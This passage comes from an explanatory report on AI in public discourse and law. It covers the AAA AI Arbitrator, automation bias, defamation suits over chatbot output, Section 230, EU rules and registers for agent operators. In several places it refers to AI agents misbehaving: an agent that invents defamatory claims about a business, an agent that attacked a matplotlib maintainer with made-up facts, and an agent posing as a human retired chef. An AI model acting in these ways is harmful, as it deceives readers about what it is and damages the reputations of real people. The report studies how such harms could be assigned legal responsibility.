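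The designers recommend continuous monitoring and human intervention when something goes wrong. Publishing every draft and predicted ranking would let outsiders check whether a popular option had disappeared. It would not reveal options the model never drafted, but participants could search the drafts for their own positions.

### AI in heated online arguments

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which keeps opponents apart, other systems help people while they are arguing. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one participant in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to word messages. The participant could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. In a randomised trial, the other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position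 on the policy under discussion.

This is a good result if the aim is to make arguments less hostile without influencing opinions, but it also means the assistant did not resolve the disagreement. The Habermas Machine did shift opinions, so it needs more careful checks for bias. An assistant can still create a disclosure problem, because someone who admires an opponent's courtesy may be reacting partly to a model's wording.

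More recent systems have joined arguments publicly, such as the YouTube agent and the Reddit climate bots mentioned in the section on r/changemyview. The YouTube agent was mocked, but Argyle's assistant avoided this because a person sent every message. Its users had also agreed to take part, while people on a public forum have usually not asked for a mediator. A bot may therefore not calm a real argument as well as the assistant did in the trial.

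### An AI tool that drafts binding decisions

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the decision is usually binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitration institution had used AI to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions).

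The AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) accepts only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. Both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and examples labelled by experts, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

The two sides first submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and each side can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and give feedback. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the human revises if necessary and signs. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page states that the parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award. This means that only the arbitrator can catch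 a mistake in the reasoning before the award becomes final.

That check matters because mistakes are hard to fix later. Under US federal law, courts can overturn an arbitration award for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but they generally cannot review the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

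*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The AAA nevertheless advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, and its website calls such savings "early results". Quinn Emanuel reported the same percentages when there were no awards, so they must have started as estimates or come from something other than completed cases. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%, which is about twice the advertised one. None of these figures measures whether the decisions are right.

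The AAA has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI Arbitrator and predicts an outcome from one side's submission. It could help a company decide not to bring a weak case. But if a company can run it repeatedly, it could try different wordings and submit the one with the best predicted outcome. An opponent who had not done this would be at a disadvantage, even if the facts favoured them.

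### Whether the human arbitrator really decides

People who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors, which is known as automation bias. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could approve the AI's reasoning instead of doing their own. The AI might also repeat biases in the awards it learned from, and outsiders would have trouble checking for this because awards are often confidential.

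*The AI Arbitrator*, a defence of the tool on the American Arbitration Association (AAA) website, expresses the hope that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true for the first few cases, but it is a weak reason to expect vigilance on an arbitrator's two-hundredth draft. Some of the savings presumably come from arbitrators spending less time on each case, and careful checking would use up the time saved. A better defence is that human decision-makers make mistakes too. Bridget McCormack, who runs the AAA and is a former chief justice of Michigan, repeatedly calls people unreliable in an interview for The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*.

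The AAA could test its arbitrators by planting errors in the drafts for mock cases. Suppose the arbitrators catch 8 out of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and correct 4 genuine errors in real cases. If genuine errors are about as easy to spot, the real drafts probably contained about ten, and about six got into final awards. The number of corrections alone would not show how many errors they missed, because an arbitrator who changes very little may have received good drafts or may not have read them closely.

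Courts have begun to face the same problem with arbitrators who use AI on their own. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs like invented citations.

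On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 574, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official summary reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are enacted. The AAA opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before the bill passed, the law firm Reed Smith expected it to keep the AI Arbitrator out of California cases, and an article in the Daily Journal predicted that the tool would become "virtually unusable" there.

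The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because a human always makes the decision. But the tool analyses the issues and proposes an outcome before the human decides, and a court could easily treat that as part of making the decision. Federal law might also override a state ban. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal statute, which generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written.

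## Who is legally responsible for what an agent writes or removes

Nobody signs most of what agents post and remove, whereas an arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award gives the losing side a named person to blame. Courts have begun to decide who is legally responsible for these posts and removals, mostly by applying old rules on defamation and negligence, and legislators have added some new rules.

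### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause some harms for which nobody is to blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them could predict and control what it would do. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

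The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in 1980, the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find one who did enough to deserve the blame. The retired chef's bad advice on garlic oil depended on a developer, a software maker, an operator and a forum, and each could truthfully say that the other three had contributed too.

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems, including those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France Flight 447. She found that people tended to blame the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. A volunteer moderator who approves a model's removals in batches could easily be blamed in the same way.

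The best reply to Matthias is that an operator can be responsible for a post without being able to predict exactly what it will say. Language models are widely known to make things up, and the operator decides whether anyone reads the output before publication. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite but can keep it on a lead. MJ Rathbun's operator chose to let the agent answer comments without asking first. This reply works well against careless operators but less well when an agent does something nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the law can make someone pay without finding them at fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

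### One false post

Suppose a member of the cooking forum asks where to buy garlic oil, and the retired chef replies that a small oil company poisoned three customers last year. The claim is false, but two restaurants cancel their orders with the company.

The company would probably sue for defamation. In the US, it generally has to prove that a false statement of fact about it reached someone else and damaged its reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. For a private business, carelessness is usually enough to show fault. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An agent has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so the claimant has to prove that a person knew the statement was false or was careless.

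In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine American lawsuits over libellous AI output. The table lists some of the best-known cases about false AI text, including three from outside the US.

| Case | What the AI wrote | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (British Columbia) | Wrong advice about a discount | Decided for the customer, 2024 |
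| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host had faced embezzlement claims | Decided for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | A campaign group took state money | Interim order against xAI, September 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state had sued a solar company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
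| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | The publishers ran scams | Order against Google, May 2026, not final when issued |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist had committed sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | An author was serving life for murder | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

In all eight cases, the defendant was a well-known company that ran the AI service itself. None involved an anonymous operator whose agent posted on someone else's forum, so they apply to the chef only by analogy.

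### The operator

The oil company's best claim is against the operator, who deployed the agent on the forum. The closest decision is LG Hamburg (2025), which also concerned an AI account that replies to people on a social platform. In August 2025 Grok, answering a user on X, listed Campact among organisations that depend heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any. Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that xAI was responsible for the posts as the account's operator and had made them its own by presenting them there. The court also thought users would give Grok's posts extra weight because Grok describes them as fact-based.

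The court issued this urgent order without an oral hearing, and xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true. German law also lets a court order someone to stop a false statement without proof of fault. An order like this would get the chef's post taken down, but it wouldn't compensate for the lost business.

The Canadian case did end in damages. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on the chatbot's advice, whereas the oil company has no dealings with the chef's operator.

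California has since barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Operators can still argue that they were not careless, that the harm was not foreseeable or that their agent did not cause it.

How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947 that American courts still sometimes use. Somebody is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

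$$B < P\,L.$$

Suppose one comment in 100,000 defames somebody, at an average loss of $50,000. The expected harm is then 50 cents a comment. If a proper check takes ten minutes and costs $3.33, checking every comment would cost more than it saved. But if only one comment in 50 names a real person or business, and all the defamatory comments are among these, the expected harm of each is $25, so an operator who publishes them unchecked is negligent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that courts could require operators to check comments about named people or businesses without requiring them to check every comment.

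If the chef had defamed a public figure, ignorance would help the operator in court, because someone who never reads an agent's posts does not know that one of them is false. But American courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of recklessness, so telling an agent not to report back could count against its operator. Leaving a post up after a complaint could also count against the operator.

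Even if nobody ordered the attack on matplotlib's maintainer, a court could hold the agent's operator liable for the invented facts if it found that the maintainer was a private person and the operator was careless. The insults about his motives would be harder to sue over, because American law largely protects opinions. If the court treated him as a public figure in the dispute over AI code, he would probably need the private messages between operator and agent to win.

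### The maker of the agent software

The maker of the agent software wrote nothing about the oil company. To hold the maker liable, the oil company would have to show that the software was defective or carelessly designed, for instance because it published without approval by default, and that this caused the post. The maker could reply that the operator could have turned approval on. None of the cases in the table tests such a claim.

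The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to bring claims against software makers, but not for harm from what an agent writes or removes. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

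The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a ruined reputation or cancelled orders. The reader who got botulism from the chef's advice has suffered a covered harm but faces another obstacle. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. The reader would have to argue that the defect lay in the software that produced the advice, and no court has yet settled whether that argument is valid.

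The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project could therefore fall outside the directive, but a company that built the same code into a paid product would still be covered.

### The developer

Developers have won one important case, a defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to ChatGPT's warnings about errors and to the journalist's admission that he had not believed the answer. Law360's *Talk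 Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but".

His comparison is stronger for a forum, because ChatGPT's users see its warnings, while readers of the cooking forum see posts that appear to come from a retired chef. A developer could still argue that it gave the text only to the operator, who knew the risks and published it anyway.

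In Illinois, James Keene is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google has made a similar argument about warnings there, saying that ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene alleges false claims about him kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he complained.

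Complaints are also central to Robby Starbuck's case against Google. Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained publicly in December 2023 and sent Google two legal notices in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, including accusations of rape. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge let the case continue, partly because Google might have known about the falsehoods and done nothing. She said the Walters case was different because it ended only after both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters had produced nothing showing that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer was probably false.

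The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck because, at this stage in Delaware, Judge Adams only had to ask whether his account was possible. She accepted for now his allegation that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck was treating the AI as unreliable except when it confessed. That is a fair point, since chatbots can invent confessions too. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that the responsible people at Google acted with actual malice. Adams also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for this motion only.

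*Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled Starbuck's earlier case before any ruling and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. It also reports that no American court had by then awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

Wolf River Electric may have a better chance of being the first to win damages. The solar company alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it, citing sources that mentioned no such lawsuit. Wolf River appears to be a private business, so it would not need to prove actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the company can also point to specific losses, such as a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated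 its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Proving that the AI summary caused losses on that scale will be much harder than proving that the summary was false.

In Germany, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), was less persuaded by the argument that users know to check. A Google AI Overview had confused two publishers with unrelated companies and answered a search about scams with "Yes". Google argued that users could follow the links. The court replied that the summary was a complete statement in itself, and that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. It also saw a gap in protection if Google were not responsible, because the publishers could not have sued the linked sites, which had never made the accusations. DW reported that Google would appeal.

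The oil company would find it harder to use these arguments against a developer, because Google both wrote and displayed the text in these cases. The oil company would also have to find out which model the chef was using before it could complain to its developer. If the operator had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer could not correct that copy even after a complaint.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The oil company could then seek compensation from a developer with money instead of searching for an anonymous operator. But if an operator ordered the lie, the developer could argue that the action was intended, so much depends on whose intention counts. It would also be hard to collect from foreign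 developers of open-weight models, and American developers might stop releasing such models because they cannot supervise how people use them. The bill is still a discussion draft and may never become law.

### The forum and Section 230

The forum is hard to sue successfully under American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The chef's operator provided the post, so the forum can probably leave it up even after the oil company complains. In the EU, a site that hosts users' posts can lose its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and doesn't act quickly.

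The legal position changes when the site's own AI writes the text. Section 230 protects a site only against claims over information from another provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. On a natural reading, a company whose model fabricates an accusation is partly responsible for creating it. xAI would have particular trouble attributing a false Grokipedia entry to another provider, because it is the developer, operator and platform.

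AI companies could argue that a model merely remixes other people's text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the false claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Companies could also argue that the chatbot is itself the other provider. Reason quotes law professor Eugene Volokh's objection that immunity would leave the victim without recourse "against anyone". Immunity would then make Matthias's philosophical gap a legal rule.

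Courts have not settled the question, but Google's arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case suggest that it did not expect Section 230 to protect it. Its three arguments concerned damages, publication and actual malice, even though a successful Section 230 defence would have been the quickest way to end the case.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a person and a model both contribute. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in California let fraud victims pursue some claims against Meta, whose AI tools had helped advertisers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that the court set no fixed rule and treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a question of fact, and warns that AI summaries of user reviews may count as new content. If the cooking forum's software summarised the discussion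 and repeated the chef's accusation, the forum might be protected from liability for the post but not for the summary.

Section 230 protects users as well as sites, so the operator of the chef agent could argue that the developer provided the text. The argument is weak because the operator chose the forum, wrote the persona and told the agent to answer questions. Those choices probably make the operator at least partly responsible for developing the post.

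### When an agent removes a post

If the forum's moderating agent instead removed a truthful warning about the garlic oil, the person who wrote it would have almost no claim in the US. In December 2024 a federal judge rejected the argument that a platform loses Section 230's protection when generative AI does its moderation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024). The plaintiff, an artist whose accounts X had suspended, also sued for breach of contract. The court held that Section 230 barred that claim too, as *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* explains on Eric Goldman's blog.

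The First Amendment gives platforms a second defence because it protects their editorial choices. In June 2025, a California court applied both defences to removals by Meta and X, according to *Facebook and Twitter Defeat Account Termination Lawsuit* on Eric Goldman's blog. Under American law, a company may therefore have to pay for what its AI writes, but hardly ever for what its AI removes.

There is good reason to protect removals from lawsuits, since few forums could afford to moderate if every spammer could sue. But the protection is the same whether a site checks its AI's decisions carefully or ignores obvious errors, so the law gives platforms little incentive to reduce wrongful removals.

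The EU regulates how platforms make moderation decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, a site that removes a post or suspends an account must normally give the user a specific explanation. The site must identify the rule and facts it relied on and disclose whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. Larger platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. They can't decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. A user who still disagrees can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision isn't binding.

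Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, could have relied on these rules. If, as reported, Meta never identified the offending post, its explanation fell short of what the Act requires. She could have complained to the regulator, and the Act also lets users claim compensation for losses that a breach causes.

The Act does not require a person to make the original decision, and "supervision" of an appeal could be minimal. An employee might approve hundreds of a model's recommendations an hour. Users would not get a real review, and the employee would be exposed to the kind of blame Elish describes. Regulators could look for this by having independent reviewers check a sample of rejected appeals.

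Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, so the cooking forum would probably have to give the author reasons but not an appeal. In Rules Hub, volunteers write the rule and Reddit's model applies it, so the volunteers and Reddit could each describe a bad removal as the other's decision.

### Duties to disclose

Disclosure laws are meant to prevent some of these harms before anyone has to sue. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence an election. The agent posing as a retired chef does neither, so this law would allow it to keep its persona.

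The EU's AI Act is broader. Its main disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026:

- Providers must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do this.
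- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They don't have to if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The exception for reviewed text is sensible because it replaces the label with somebody the reader can hold responsible. It also covers text that was reviewed carelessly, as long as somebody accepts responsibility for it.

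The Act applies these duties to open-source systems too, but it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users of AI systems. A hobbyist who assembles and runs an agent may still have duties as its provider, but this is unclear. The Act does little for victims directly. As LG München I noted when the publishers sued Google, the Act lets people complain to a regulator and leaves their claims to other laws.

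### Agent identifiers and registers of operators

Any claim against the chef's operator depends on finding that person. In the US, the oil company could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the forum hand over the account's email and internet addresses. The company that sold access to the model may have better records, because it took payment for that access. But each step takes time, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

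Identifiers would make it quicker to find who is responsible for an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it, such as who is responsible for it. Making owners traceable, as Shambaugh called for after the matplotlib attack, would require something similar. The identifier could work like a car's number plate. Everyone on the forum would see the chef's identifier, but only the registrar would know the operator's name, which it would release after a court order.

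Registration would help most with careless operators who have little to hide. A victim could complaint directly to the operator, who might not know what the agent had written. Forums could notice that an agent blocked on one site was causing the same trouble on another. A forum could also remove an agent just for being unregistered, as Wikipedia did with TomWikiAssist.

Registration deals much better with negligence than with manipulation, because operators with something to hide would not register. They could run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where they could remove any identifier a developer attached. They could also give the registrar a false name, or buy accounts that real people had opened, as IntelEye says it did. The Iranian and Chinese states would not register their campaigns, and an American court could do little about the campaigns even if they did.

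To catch unregistered agents, a site has to know which of its other accounts belong to people. Detecting AI text is too unreliable for this, so a strict rule would push sites towards checking everybody's identity. That would seriously harm people who have good reasons to write anonymously, such as employees who report wrongdoing or patients with an embarrassing illness.

Governments also have an interest in unmasking their critics. According to MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025), users who had criticised American immigration raids and named individual officers fought subpoenas for their identities in 2025. A magistrate judge ordered Meta not to comply while the challenge continued. American courts offer some protection. Delaware's Supreme Court, for example, held in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) that a public figure suing an anonymous critic must produce substantial evidence of defamation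 before unmasking the critic. A register with weaker safeguards would let people get round such rulings.

Registers can leak, too. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites in 2011, and the next year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement because it violated free speech. Moltbook had a small register, a database that linked its agents to their owners, and anyone could open it within days of the site's launch.

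*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less intrusive check. A trusted organisation would confirm once that somebody is a real person, and cryptography would let that person prove it to a website without revealing their name. Each person could get only one credential from an issuer, so an operator who wanted a thousand accounts on a site would need a thousand people. Someone could still lend a credential to an agent, and people without identity documents might have trouble getting one. The credential would limit the size of a fake crowd but not identify the person behind a single abusive agent.

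A sensible first step would be to require identifiers only for agents that publish without a person's approval, and only on sites that choose to admit them. The site could hold the operator's details and release them under the same legal test that protects anonymous human authors. Unregistered operators could still use AI to draft posts, but would have to read and approve each one. A determined liar could still evade these rules. If the chef's operator had followed them, the oil company could name the operator in its claim. If not, the forum could remove the chef for that reason alone.
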